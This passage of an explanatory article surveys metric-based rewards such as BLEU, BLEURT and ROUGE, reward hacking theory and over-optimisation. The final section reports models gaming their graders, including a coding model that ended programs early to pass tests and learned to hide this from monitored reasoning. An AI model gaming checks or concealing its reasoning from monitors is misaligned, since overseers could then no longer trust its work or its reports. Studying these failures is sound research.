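Simple measures can then show how common a fault is, for example by counting identical outputs, finding the share of questions that ask "what year", or checking style accuracy after deleting the first word. Such measures can also mislead. WMT's organisers used a program to find outputs in the wrong language, but it often mistook Serbian in the Latin alphabet for Croatian.

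Hosking and Riedel suggested a different precaution: leave the model as it is and use the reward only to choose among several of its outputs. This suits a reward that can detect bad outputs but can't rank good ones. It also limits the damage a flawed reward can do. If a model writes 20 candidates independently, the probability that a particular text is among them is at most 20 times its original probability. A model that would write the hotel text once in a million attempts would therefore return it at most 20 times in a million, however high its BLEURT score. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, and it increased the hotel text's share to more than a third of all outputs.

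Pombal and colleagues cite several studies in which people preferred translations selected with a metric to those from greedy search, so selection can bring real improvements. But the model must write many candidates for each translation, whereas a trained model writes only one. Selection also inflates scores on the metric used to select, so developers still need an independent test to measure how much the translations have improved.

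## Why did BLEU work as a reward for instruction following in 2025?

*BLEUBERI* (Chang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) used BLEU as the reward for instruction following, even though open-ended answers seem especially unsuited to matching against a reference. The results came close to those of a reward model, a large network trained on people's choices between answers. This is the strongest evidence that an n-gram reward can improve text.

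### BLEU and people's choices between chat answers

Chang and colleagues first checked how often the answer people prefer also gets the higher BLEU score. They used 889 prompts from Chatbot Arena, where users compare two models' answers and choose the better one. The prompts came without reference answers, so the researchers had strong language models write some.

| Method | Agreement with users (%) |
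|---|---|
| Always choose the longer answer | 65.1 |
| BLEU with five references | 74.2 |
| Reward model, 8 billion parameters | 76.7 |
| Reward model, 27 billion parameters | 77.6 |

The paper reports 75.6% for the larger reward model in its introduction but 77.6% in its results section, so BLEU was either 1.4 or 3.4 points behind. With 889 prompts, each percentage has a margin of error of about three points.

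BLEU did much worse on single translations, where the smoothed version matched the judges' choice about 61% of the time. Chat answers may be easier to compare because the two models often differ greatly in ability and Chang and colleagues left out ties. The answers are also longer. A 300-word answer contains nearly 300 n-grams of each length, so some of the random variation in matching may average out within one answer, as it does over a translation test set. Nobody has tested these explanations.

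ROUGE-L and BERTScore matched users' judgments about as often as BLEU did, so the result isn't specific to BLEU. Averaging BLEU with a reward model worked better than using either alone, which suggests that their errors are partly different.

### Training on BLEU

The training prompts came from a pool of 50,000, mostly writing tasks, each with one reference answer. People had written about 45% of the reference answers, and models such as ChatGPT had written the rest. Chang and colleagues ran the untrained model on the whole pool and kept the 5,000 prompts where its answers scored lowest on BLEU. During training, GRPO compared eight answers to each prompt.

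For comparison, the researchers trained some copies of the models with the smaller reward model and others by maximum likelihood on the references (supervised fine-tuning). GPT-4.1-mini then judged the models' answers to four sets of test prompts. The table shows average scores out of 100.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
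| Likelihood, one pass through the data | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
| Likelihood, as many updates as BLEU training | 45.8 | 37.7 | 32.1 |
| BLEU reward | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |
| Reward model | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |
| Developer's own chat version | 51.2 | 39.6 | 40.1 |

Training with BLEU as the reward produced most of the gain from training with the reward model on the larger Qwen model, and about 60% of it on the smaller one. On Llama, BLEU did slightly better than the reward model. Random rewards gave no meaningful gain, so the improvement came from BLEU and not from running GRPO alone.

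With the same number of weight updates, likelihood training beat BLEU training on both Qwen models and matched it on Llama. BLEU training did beat a single pass of likelihood training on both Qwen models, but it made 1,250 updates, far more than a single pass does. Chang and colleagues rightly say that no comparison between the two methods is strictly fair. Still, BLEU needs references, and anyone who has them could apparently do about as well by training the model to imitate them.

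BLEU training did not particularly hurt performance on creative prompts, where matching one reference seems least sensible. On the creative part of one benchmark, the BLEU-trained Qwen2.5-7B scored 66.7, compared with 67.2 for the model trained with the reward model and 60.4 for the likelihood-trained model.

### Human ratings and factual accuracy

AI judges tend to overrate long answers, as Li and colleagues found with GPT-4. The BLEU-trained Qwen2.5-7B averaged 686 tokens (word pieces) per answer, compared with 554 for the model trained with the reward model, so its benchmark scores may be slightly inflated.

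Chang and colleagues therefore asked two people to compare the two models' answers to 120 prompts, without knowing which model had written each. One rated the BLEU-trained model's answer better or tied in 67.5% of cases, and the other in 52.5%. The second person preferred the other model's answer in the remaining 47.5%, and may have preferred it more often overall, since some of the 52.5% could be ties. Both raters were co-authors of the paper, though they hadn't set up the test or seen any outputs before. The ratings are good evidence that BLEU training didn't produce the broken text of earlier experiments, but there are too few to show that the two rewards are equally good. Nobody compared the BLEU-trained model with the likelihood-trained one in this way.

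They also measured factual accuracy with VeriScore, a program that splits an answer into claims and searches the web for support for each one. The score depends on the share of claims that are supported and on whether the answer contains enough supported claims.

| Questions | Likelihood | Reward model | BLEU reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| FreshQA | 45.0 | 60.7 | 60.5 |
| LongFact | 81.6 | 87.0 | 89.0 |
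| AskHistorians | 51.4 | 50.5 | 54.2 |

The BLEU-trained model did best on two of the three sets and practically tied for first on the third. It also had the highest share of supported claims on all three. On FreshQA, 63.9% of its claims were supported, compared with 56.0% for the model trained with the reward model.

However, VeriScore doesn't check whether an answer as a whole is right. When asked for the age of the oldest living person, the BLEU-trained model named Kane Tanaka. VeriScore accepted the claim that she was the oldest living person but rejected the claim that she was still alive in October 2023. It also gave credit for padding, such as the claim that she had lived through the Second World War.

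### Later comparisons with other rewards

A separate test was less favourable to BLEU. In *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models with GRPO on 10,000 prompts, using references written by GPT-4o-mini. The table gives averages over five instruction-following benchmarks. These averages aren't comparable with the earlier ones because the benchmarks and scales differ.

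| Training | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6 | 11.6 |
| Random reward | 11.0 | 12.6 |
| BLEU reward | 23.8 | 31.6 |
| Likelihood on the same prompts | 26.7 | 36.3 |
| Reference likelihood as reward | 27.5 | 36.7 |
| Rubric as reward | 28.3 | 37.2 |
| Reward model | 28.8 | 37.3 |
| Key words and style checks | 31.1 | 39.8 |

The reference-likelihood reward is the probability the model itself gives to the reference's words. For the rubric reward, GPT-4o-mini checks the answer against a list of requirements. The last row is the researchers' own method, which rewards an answer for containing important words from the reference in the right order and for matching the reference's length and formatting.

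BLEU again produced a large gain, about four fifths of the reward model's gain on the 7B model. Part of this gain also appears on IFEval, a benchmark that uses programs rather than an AI judge to check whether answers obey instructions such as word limits. The 7B model's IFEval score rose from 24.7 to 39.5 with BLEU, but only to 28.3 with random rewards.

But in Jiang and colleagues' experiments, BLEU did worse than every other reward except the random one, and worse than ordinary likelihood training. They chose their prompts at random, which probably lowered BLEU's results. In one *BLEUBERI* experiment, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 40.7 after training on 1,000 random prompts and 45.3 after training on the 1,000 hardest. Jiang and colleagues were also testing BLEU as a rival to their own method.

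Using BLEU means nobody has to collect human preferences and train a reward model first, which matters more than BLEU's speed. Chang and colleagues found that a fast implementation scored an answer about 48 times as quickly as their 8-billion-parameter reward model, but most of the training time goes on other work, such as writing the answers. In Jiang and colleagues' runs, a training step took 122 seconds with BLEU and 132 with a reward model, a saving of 7%.

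*Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) reports a larger gap between BLEU and a reward model. On chat and creative writing, the published BLEU-trained version of Qwen2.5-7B averaged 19.7, while a version trained with a reward model to reason before answering averaged 30.2. For Llama-3.1-8B, the averages were 11.6 and 24.0. The models also differed in their training prompts and in whether they reasoned first, so the gap can't be attributed to the reward alone.

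### Which explanations hold up

Chang and colleagues attribute BLEU's success as a reward to better starting models, high-quality references and better training algorithms. Two other plausible reasons are that long answers share facts and formatting with a reference, and that training stopped before the models learned to game BLEU.

The untrained Qwen model could write fluently but often failed to follow the request. When asked for headlines about bio-energy, it produced a programming exercise about baskets of fruit, with some Korean mixed in. Almost any headline about bio-energy shares more n-grams with the reference than that output does. Training on BLEU can therefore get such a model to answer the question, even if BLEU can't distinguish a good answer from a slightly better one.

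The experiments on prompt difficulty fit this account. Training on the 1,000 prompts with the lowest initial BLEU scores raised the Qwen2.5-7B average from 34.3 to 45.3, while training on the 1,000 with the highest lowered it to 33.4. According to the paper, training helped at every level of difficulty, but its figures contradict this. The hard prompts presumably include many that the model had ignored or misunderstood. On the easy ones, BLEU was used to rank answers that were already similar to the reference.

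If this is right, BLEU should help less, or do harm, when the starting model already follows instructions. Li and colleagues started from such models and used ROUGE-L as the reward. GPT-4's average rating of the 1.5-billion-parameter model fell from 3.21 to 2.62 out of 5, and the share of answers rated 4 or 5 fell from 39% to 9%. But ROUGE-L is a different metric from BLEU, and about a third of the references were casual answers from Reddit, so the starting model may not be the only reason for the drop.

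Translation offers a cleaner comparison because Feng and colleagues trained both a 3B model and a stronger 7B model on BLEU with the same references. For Chinese to English, BLEU training lowered the 7B model's XCOMET score to 82.1 but raised the 3B model's from 76.8 to 81.7. Both ended up near 82, as though BLEU training led to a fixed level of quality whether a model started above or below it. For translation into Chinese, however, the 3B model's score fell slightly and the 7B model's hardly changed.

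A starting model can also be too weak. The original Llama model had probably seen few instructions, so Chang and colleagues first trained it by maximum likelihood on all 50,000 prompts. They didn't test using BLEU as the reward without this step.

In their ablations, Chang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on the 1,000 hardest prompts with references from different writers. The results support a narrower claim than "strong references help".

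| Writer of the references | Average length (tokens) | Benchmark average |
|---|---|---|
| Original mix of people and models | – | 45.3 |
| o4-mini | 400 | 42.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 300 | 42.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | – | 41.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 400 | 41.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 670 | 34.6 |

Gemini ranked highest of these models on Chatbot Arena, but training on its references did not improve the model, probably because they were too long. The trained model could write at most 512 tokens, fewer than an average Gemini reference, so the brevity penalty would have lowered the scores of even its best answers. Length also affected BLEU's agreement with users, which was 69.5% with Gemini's references, which were 4.5 times as long as the answers, and over 72% with Claude's.

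Except for Gemini, the choice of model to write the references made little difference. References from a small Llama model worked nearly as well as Claude's. Across the five models, the correlation between how well BLEU agreed with users and how well training worked was 0.34. With only five points, this is close to no evidence, though the paper calls it moderately strong. Very weak references might still do harm. When a model with half a billion parameters wrote the references, BLEU agreed with users only 60.9% of the time, but nobody trained on those references.

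One explanation is that better answers share more facts and formatting with the reference, though the evidence for this is mostly examples. One prompt asks for the world population in 2000, in Ukrainian and in English. The answer users preferred had a BLEU score of 0.18, compared with 0.10 for the other, partly because it shared the number 6.1 and the two language headings with the reference. In such cases, matching n-grams reflect something users care about.

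Jiang and colleagues provide indirect support. Rewarding only the reference's important words raised the 3B model's average score from 9.6 to 28.3, and rewarding only style raised it from 9.6 to 18.1. So a reference's words can carry a lot of useful information, and its length and formatting carry some too.

Their experiments also suggest why BLEU is hard to exploit by padding answers. In the full method, the reward for each key point is the length of the longest sequence of key words that the answer and the reference share, divided by the larger of their two key-word counts. When the researchers instead rewarded only the fraction of key words present, the model wrote very long answers to fit more of them in, and the average fell from 31.1 to 17.8. BLEU discourages such padding because it uses precision.

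BLEU still can't check any particular fact. Leaving one "not" out of an exact copy of a 300-word reference would lower the score only to 0.99. Training on BLEU can make answers more accurate on average only if true statements tend to share more wording with the references than false ones do.

BLEU may have worked partly because training was short. In the main experiments, the models saw each of the 5,000 prompts once, and nobody has tested whether longer training would lead them to game BLEU. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 45.3 after training on the 1,000 hardest prompts and 44.6 after training on 5,000, but the extra prompts were easier, which could explain the difference by itself.

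The BLEU-trained Qwen models began 27% (7B) and 52% (3B) of their answers with "Certainly!", but fewer than 1% of the references contain "Certainly!", so copying the references can't explain the habit. Chang and colleagues suspect that GRPO amplified a tendency left over from the model's original training, an amplification that resembles the peakiness effect in translation. The models trained with the reward model similarly tended to start with "Sure!".

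### Speech models

BLEU has also worked as a reward for models that listen to speech and respond in text. Elmakies, Aronowitz and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Speech Understanding in Speech-Aware Language Models with GRPO*, trained IBM's Granite Speech models to answer questions about audiobook recordings and to translate spoken English into German. BLEU training beat likelihood training on both tasks. For the larger model, the BLEU score for translation fell from 32.48 to 31.62 with likelihood training but rose to 35.08 with the BLEU reward.

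They then trained the smaller model to answer questions with other metrics as the reward.

| Training | BLEU | ROUGE-L | METEOR | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 40.88 | 61.50 | 64.64 | 94.15 |
| BLEU reward | 44.90 | 64.88 | 68.48 | 94.45 |
| ROUGE-L reward | 37.95 | 65.44 | 59.27 | 93.56 |
| METEOR reward | 37.69 | 62.63 | 70.25 | 94.04 |

Each metric was highest when it was the reward, usually at the expense of others. Training on ROUGE-L or METEOR pushed BLEU below its level after likelihood training. Only training on BLEU raised all four scores. Elmakies and colleagues chose BLEU because training on it gave the best average over six metrics. Even with BLEU excluded from that average, training on BLEU still comes first, 0.8 points ahead of training on METEOR.

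All of these metrics compare the answer with the same reference, so they can't show whether the answers were more correct or useful. Nobody rated the answers or translations. The training also diverged without a KL penalty, especially on larger datasets. Feng and colleagues trained their translation models on BLEU without one, so the penalty isn't always necessary.

### Where matching a reference works badly

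In Chang and colleagues' comparison of 18,219 pairs of chat answers, BLEU matched users' preferences best on writing and code, and poorly on mathematics and reasoning. One probable reason is that a correct solution can differ from the reference in notation or steps, while a wrong one can copy most of the reference and make a mistake in the last line. For such problems, a program that checks the final answer is a better reward.

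A reward that replaces BLEU with a judge that recognises paraphrases can still depend on a single reference. *ARES* (2026) compares four rewards for GRPO, each based on a language model's judgement. Scoring answers by their similarity to a reference gave the best result on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, at 50.13, but the lowest average across all the benchmarks, below rubrics written for each question. The paper attributes this to HealthBench favouring answers that cover much the same content as a standard one, whereas other open-ended tasks allow good answers that differ from the reference.

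## What general pattern of proxy gaming does this belong to?

BLEU, CIDEr and BLEURT are proxies, measurable quantities that researchers optimise in place of what they want. Their failures are examples of Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975, writing about British monetary policy, that statistical relationships tend to break down once policymakers use them for control. The better-known version is that a measure stops being a good measure once people target it.

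Goodhart's law does not explain why a measure stops working. The reason matters because some failures only waste effort, while others make the text worse. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four mechanisms in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*.

### Four ways a proxy can fail

Regressional failure comes from noise. If an output's score is its quality plus a random error, choosing the highest scores favours outputs with large positive errors as well as good outputs. With BLEU, this occurs when a search selects "postponed" over "delayed" only because the reference happens to use "postponed".

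If quality and error are independent and both follow a bell curve, the expected quality of an output rises with its score, but only by this fraction of the rise:

variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error)

When quality and noise have equal variance, an output that scores 2 points above average is on average 1 point better. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) point out in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that such noise can't make quality fall. It could explain a disappointing gain, such as Google's in translation, but not why a summariser would stop writing sentences.

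Extremal failure occurs when optimisation produces outputs unlike those people used to check the proxy. BLEU tracks quality fairly well among ordinary translation systems, but Smith and colleagues' search went outside that range, assembling scrambled sentences with an average BLEU score of 50.

In causal failure, the rewarded feature normally accompanies quality but doesn't produce it. Captions containing "with a" often match a reference because the phrase is followed by the name of something in the picture, but CIDEr-trained models produced captions that ended at "with a".

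Adversarial failure requires someone who knows about the metric and has a different goal. Manheim and Garrabrant mention the story, possibly a legend, that British officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people began breeding the snakes. The closest case with text metrics is the 2025 WMT contest, where some entrants trained their systems on a metric the organisers used for ranking.

These mechanisms often occur together, and the damage depends heavily on how large the proxy's rare errors are. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses a score that equals the goal plus an error. Errors that follow a bell curve do little harm. But if very large errors are common enough compared with very large values of the goal, score and goal become negatively correlated among the top scores. BLEU's errors are limited because its maximum is 1, but a model trained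 on any metric may still find the few outputs that the metric overrates most, even if they are too rare to affect the metric's average accuracy.

### When is a reward hackable?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. Let J₁(π) be the average proxy reward of a model π, and J₂(π) its average true reward. The two rewards are hackable, relative to a set of possible models, if the set contains two models π and π′ such that:

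J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

A proxy is hackable if moving from one model to another can raise the proxy while lowering the true reward. In the drug example, let π always write the correct paraphrase, "regulators refused to license the medicine for under-twelves", and let π′ always write "the drug was approved for children under twelve". BLEU gives π a score of 0 and π′ a score of 0.61. A reader who gives 1 for a true translation and 0 for a false one would give π 1 and π′ 0, so BLEU is hackable.

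A proxy can leave out part of the goal without being hackable, at least if the set of models is small. Skalse and colleagues imagine a robot that follows a fixed plan and should clean three equally important rooms. A reward for cleaning the attic and the bedroom can't be hacked, because no plan with a higher reward cleans fewer rooms. But if only the attic counts, the robot earns more for cleaning it than for cleaning both other rooms, so the reward is hackable.

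Text generators choose their outputs at random, which makes the condition much harder to meet. Suppose outputs A, B and C have true rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0 and proxy rewards of 1, 0.8 and 0. The proxy ranks the three outputs correctly. But a model that writes A 60% of the time and C otherwise has an average true reward of 0.6, while a model that always writes B has 0.5. Their average proxy rewards are 0.6 and 0.8, so the proxy ranks the worse model higher. Skalse and colleagues prove that when every random mixture of actions is possible, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all models exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is the same for every model.

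Almost every usable reward is therefore hackable, which limits how useful the definition is. Skalse and colleagues conclude that learned rewards can't be safely optimised, but they call their definition arguably too strict and stress that a hackable reward need not lead to hacking. The definition doesn't account for how likely training is to move from one of the two models it compares to the other.

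In *Correlated Proxies* (2024), Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan offer a more practical definition of reward hacking. The proxy must correlate with the true reward on a base model's behaviour, and optimising the proxy must bring the true reward below the base model's. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this definition as less strict than Skalse and colleagues'.

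By this standard, Paulus and colleagues' ROUGE-only summariser was hacking its reward, since people rated its summaries less readable and less relevant than those of the likelihood-trained model. The BLEU-trained chat models of 2025 were not hacking theirs, because they were rated higher than the models they started from. Both rewards are hackable in Skalse and colleagues' sense.

### Quality that rises and then falls

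Laidlaw and colleagues' definition compares only the start and end of training. Between those points, true quality often rises and then falls while the proxy keeps rising, a pattern researchers call over-optimisation.

An example in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows how proxy gaming can happen. A model writes a good output (quality 0.9) 49% of the time, a mediocre one (0.6) 49% of the time, and a bad one (0.4) 2% of the time. A flawed reward function scores them 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64, respectively. Reward and quality have a correlation of 0.88 in the model's ordinary output, so the reward looks excellent. The table shows what happens when a program draws several outputs and keeps the one with the highest reward.

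| Outputs drawn | Average reward | Average quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 4 | 0.613 | 0.844 |
| 20 | 0.627 | 0.734 |
| 100 | 0.637 | 0.466 |

With four draws, choosing by reward mostly replaces the mediocre output with the good one. With 100 draws, the bad output is among the candidates 87% of the time, and choosing by reward selects it whenever it appears.

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) found the same pattern with human readers in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. They trained a reward model on people's choices between summaries of Reddit posts, then trained summarisers on that reward with KL penalties of different strengths. People compared the results with reference summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but heavier optimisation made them worse, until the reward model's predictions became negatively correlated with people's preferences.

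The reference summary of one post is about a 28-year-old man in San Jose who would like to learn gymnastics. The over-optimised summary begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons" and ends with "pls". Summaries of other posts, about a broken fridge or a secretive girlfriend, reused the same phrases. They still conveyed the gist, which may be why the reward model scored them highly.

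To compare rewards, Stiennon and colleagues generated up to 2,048 summaries of a post and kept the one that scored best on ROUGE or on a reward model. Quality peaked at fewer summaries with ROUGE, and at a much lower level. Selection alone was enough to over-optimize ROUGE, without any training.

They also measured how often each metric agreed with a person about which of two summaries was better.

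| Model that wrote the summaries | ROUGE (%) | Larger reward model (%) | Another person (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller, likelihood-trained | 57.7 | 70.8 | 68.6 |
| Larger, likelihood-trained | 56.9 | 69.7 | 70.8 |
| Larger, trained on human feedback | 49.9 | 62.3 | 60.4 |

ROUGE wasn't very accurate to begin with, and it did no better than chance at predicting which of two summaries from the best model people would prefer. The model hadn't trained on ROUGE, so gaming can't be the reason. People also agreed less with one another about these summaries, which suggests that the pairs had become harder to tell apart.

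The reward models could detect differences in meaning that overlap scores and word mover's distance miss. The larger reward model scored the original summary higher than a version with people's roles swapped about 97% of the time. The garbled summaries came from training on a smaller reward model, so that result doesn't directly test whether such sensitivity prevents over-optimisation. But the smaller models also passed the role test more than 90% of the time, so passing it doesn't guarantee that a reward model will prevent over-optimisation.

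### Measuring the curve

Human ratings are too expensive for tracing such curves in detail, so Gao and colleagues replaced them with labels from a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller proxy models on these labels. They then optimised answers against a proxy and checked them with the gold model.

They measured the amount of optimisation by d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. For selecting the best of n answers, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. These formulas fitted the average gold score R, which they set to zero at the start:

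Selecting the best of n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The coefficient α describes the initial gain and β how strongly over-optimisation cuts into it. Their values depend on the proxy and on the method. With α = 1 and β = 0.3, which are invented values, the formula for selection gives these scores:

| Answers drawn (n) | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.76 |
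| 43 | 1.67 | 0.83 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.66 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.16 |

Gao and colleagues chose the selection formula using results up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning is less certain because it implies an infinitely steep rise at the start, so it can't hold there.

Larger proxy models and more training data gave better gold scores. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than guessing. Using a larger model to write the answers didn't make the gold score peak earlier.

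At any given distance from the starting model, the KL penalty raised the proxy score but did not measurably improve the gold score. Its effect was like that of stopping training early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings. The penalty that keeps a BLEU-trained model fluent may likewise only limit how far training goes.

The gold model's scores aren't perfect either. One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of 10 answers was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 described a tornado and scored −0.34. The best of 30,000 was about potholes damaging vehicles and scored 0.55, higher than the right answer. A single question is noisy evidence, but the example shows that these curves measure the gap between two models, not between a model and the truth.

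Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) made newer and larger measurements in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. Their gold model has 70 billion parameters, and they selected from up to 8,192 answers. They wanted to know how the highest achievable gold score depends on M, the number of comparisons used to train the proxy. In their simplified mathematical model, the gain can't exceed:

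σ √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

Here K is the KL divergence, σ is the spread in quality, and p is the share of possible answers that suit a given prompt. Once K passes the logarithm, moving further from the starting model can't raise this limit unless there is more data.

In the experiments, the peak rose very slowly, roughly in line with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. Exact proportionality would mean that going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raised the peak by only 40%. With the smallest proxy, log M fitted almost equally well, so the slowness is better established than the exact formula. Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted existing answers, and left tests with human preferences and actual training to later work. Adding preference data also can't help BLEU, because BLEU isn't trained on any.

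Optimizing an imperfect proxy doesn't always make quality rise and then fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the simple case of a reward that is always too high by the same amount. It still ranks every output correctly, so selecting on it does no harm. Depending on which outputs the errors favour, quality can rise throughout, fall from the start, or fall and then recover. The paper also cites a 2026 experiment by Wahi that closely resembles n-gram gaming. A prompt change made a model imitate the wording of the expected explanations, which raised its measured agreement with them from 23.1% to 80.0% but made it no more precise at identifying defects.

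The problem also occurs without policy gradients. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports a similar decline in methods that train directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model. Retraining the reward model on fresh human feedback slows over-optimisation, but each round helps less. The survey also found that reward models that reason before giving a verdict did better on validation tests, but this advantage shrank and often reversed when researchers used them for training. TERp was an earlier example of a metric that was better for evaluation but worse as a training target.

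### How learned rewards go wrong

A learned reward can be nearly perfect on its test data and still train a text generator to write badly. Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues (2022) demonstrate this in *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation*. They trace the failure to mislabelled training examples, misleading patterns in correctly labelled ones, and kinds of text that the examples don't cover.

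In one study, researchers treated Sudoku as text generation because a program can check whether the output is correct. The model received the first 36 to 80 numbers of a grid and had to write the rest. The reward came from a classifier trained to recognise valid grids, and the researchers planted a different flaw in its training data for each experiment.

| Flaw in the classifier's training data | Classifier's test accuracy (%) | Valid grids during reinforcement learning (%) |
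|---|---|---|
| 0.05% of grids wrongly labelled valid, all ending in 7 | 99.3 | under 15 |
| Nearly all invalid grids repeat a number in the last row | 99.9 | about 7 |
| All grids end in 1 | 96.5 | under 10 |

In the first experiment, the classifier learned from 500 mislabelled grids out of a million that any grid ending in 7 was valid. Under reinforcement learning, the generator soon ended about 85% of its grids with 7, and the average reward rose above 0.8. Likelihood training on the same flawed data gave 74.7% valid grids, because imitating a few bad examples does little harm.

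In the second, every label was correct, but the classifier could judge almost every grid correctly by checking only the last row. The generator learned to avoid repeats in that row and got the other rows wrong. In the third, the classifier accepted only one of 1,000 invalid grids ending in 1, but it accepted 659 of 1,000 invalid grids ending in other numbers, a kind it had never seen.

Pang and colleagues found similar problems with real text. They trained a Chinese-to-English translation model with a reward for each word, based on errors that experts had marked in earlier translations. The experts had accepted 98.3% of the ellipses ("..."), so an ellipsis earned a high reward almost anywhere. Soon more than three quarters of the translations contained one. BLEU never exceeded 21.0, compared with 23.1 after likelihood training. In another run, the model favoured the word "conduct" and wrote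 that countries "have been able to conduct the evidence". This resembles the captions ending in "with a", though CIDEr's weakness came from its formula and not from human ratings.

Gaps in a classifier's training data led a summarization model to produce uselessly short summaries. The classifier judged whether a summary was faithful to several articles, but its shortest training example had seven tokens. After training, more than 90% of the model's summaries had at most two tokens. Summaries that short contain almost no false claims because they contain almost no information.

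BLEURT's training data contained very few long or repetitive translations. When Pang and colleagues used BLEURT as a reward for German-to-English translation, the BLEURT score rose from 63.9 to 65.5, but translations of long sentences became more repetitive. BLEURT scored highly repetitive translations of long sentences at 42.7 and less repetitive ones at 42.3, so the reward did not discourage repetition. Yan and colleagues' hotel text is a more extreme case of BLEURT misjudging text unlike its training data.

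The Sudoku results show that this can happen, but they do not measure how often it does. The researchers designed the flaws and chose the KL penalty that gave the highest reward, which favours gaming. They say they did not study how easily gaming arises in practice.

The proposed remedies either repair the reward or restrict the generator with likelihood training, KL penalties or discriminators. But a KL penalty didn't stop the ellipses from spreading, and repetition remained a problem even with a strong penalty. Keeping the generator close to its starting model also rules out better solutions when there are few good references to learn from.

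Researchers can repair the reward by having people rate the model's newest outputs and retraining the reward on those ratings. This corrects the scores of outputs that the old reward overrated. Pang and colleagues consider the method effective but expensive, especially for translation, which may need professional translators. It also can't correct a bias that all the raters share.

### Language models and their graders

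Recent language models still game rewards that leave out part of the goal. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal reasoning model trained with GRPO. Its reward rose during training, but its accuracy on 320 test questions fell by 43 percentage points. The model got 141 questions wrong that it had previously answered correctly, and corrected only 4 that it had previously got wrong. Its answers grew by 86 words on average and contained more citations and legal jargon. The paper calls this behaviour strategic abstention.

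The decline began early in training, with accuracy on a smaller test set falling from 50% to 33% between steps 15 and 45. The logged KL divergence was still below 0.01 during that period, so a penalty on it would have had little effect.

*What Broke & Why* (2026) reports a milder case in an AI agent. The training reward was about 0.50 while the share of answers that exactly matched the correct one fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. The agent had learned to look busy, well-formatted and grounded in sources. Exact matching is itself a crude comparison of wording, so correct answers phrased differently could explain some of the fall, but the paper attributes the fall to the reward's design.

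Simply reinforcing whatever scores well could explain both cases, as it explains captions that end in "with a". Models that write out their reasoning can also work out how to deceive a grader. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI describe a model that was supposed to write code that passes a set of tests. It learned to end the program before all the tests had run, which counted as a pass, and it sometimes stated this plan in its written reasoning. When the researchers penalised such reasoning, the model could learn to keep cheating without mentioning it.

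The test program has the same basic weakness as BLEU, because it checks for a sign of success rather than whether the work is done. But a translation model trained on BLEU has no knowledge of the metric, so it finds a trick only if random sampling happens to produce one, and it usually needs many samples to learn it. A model that can read the tests, or guess what a grader looks for, can construct a trick that ordinary sampling would almost never produce.

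This is much closer to Manheim and Garrabrant's adversarial failure. Gao and colleagues thought their 2022 models were too weak to cause it, and warned that their formulas might no longer hold once models could.
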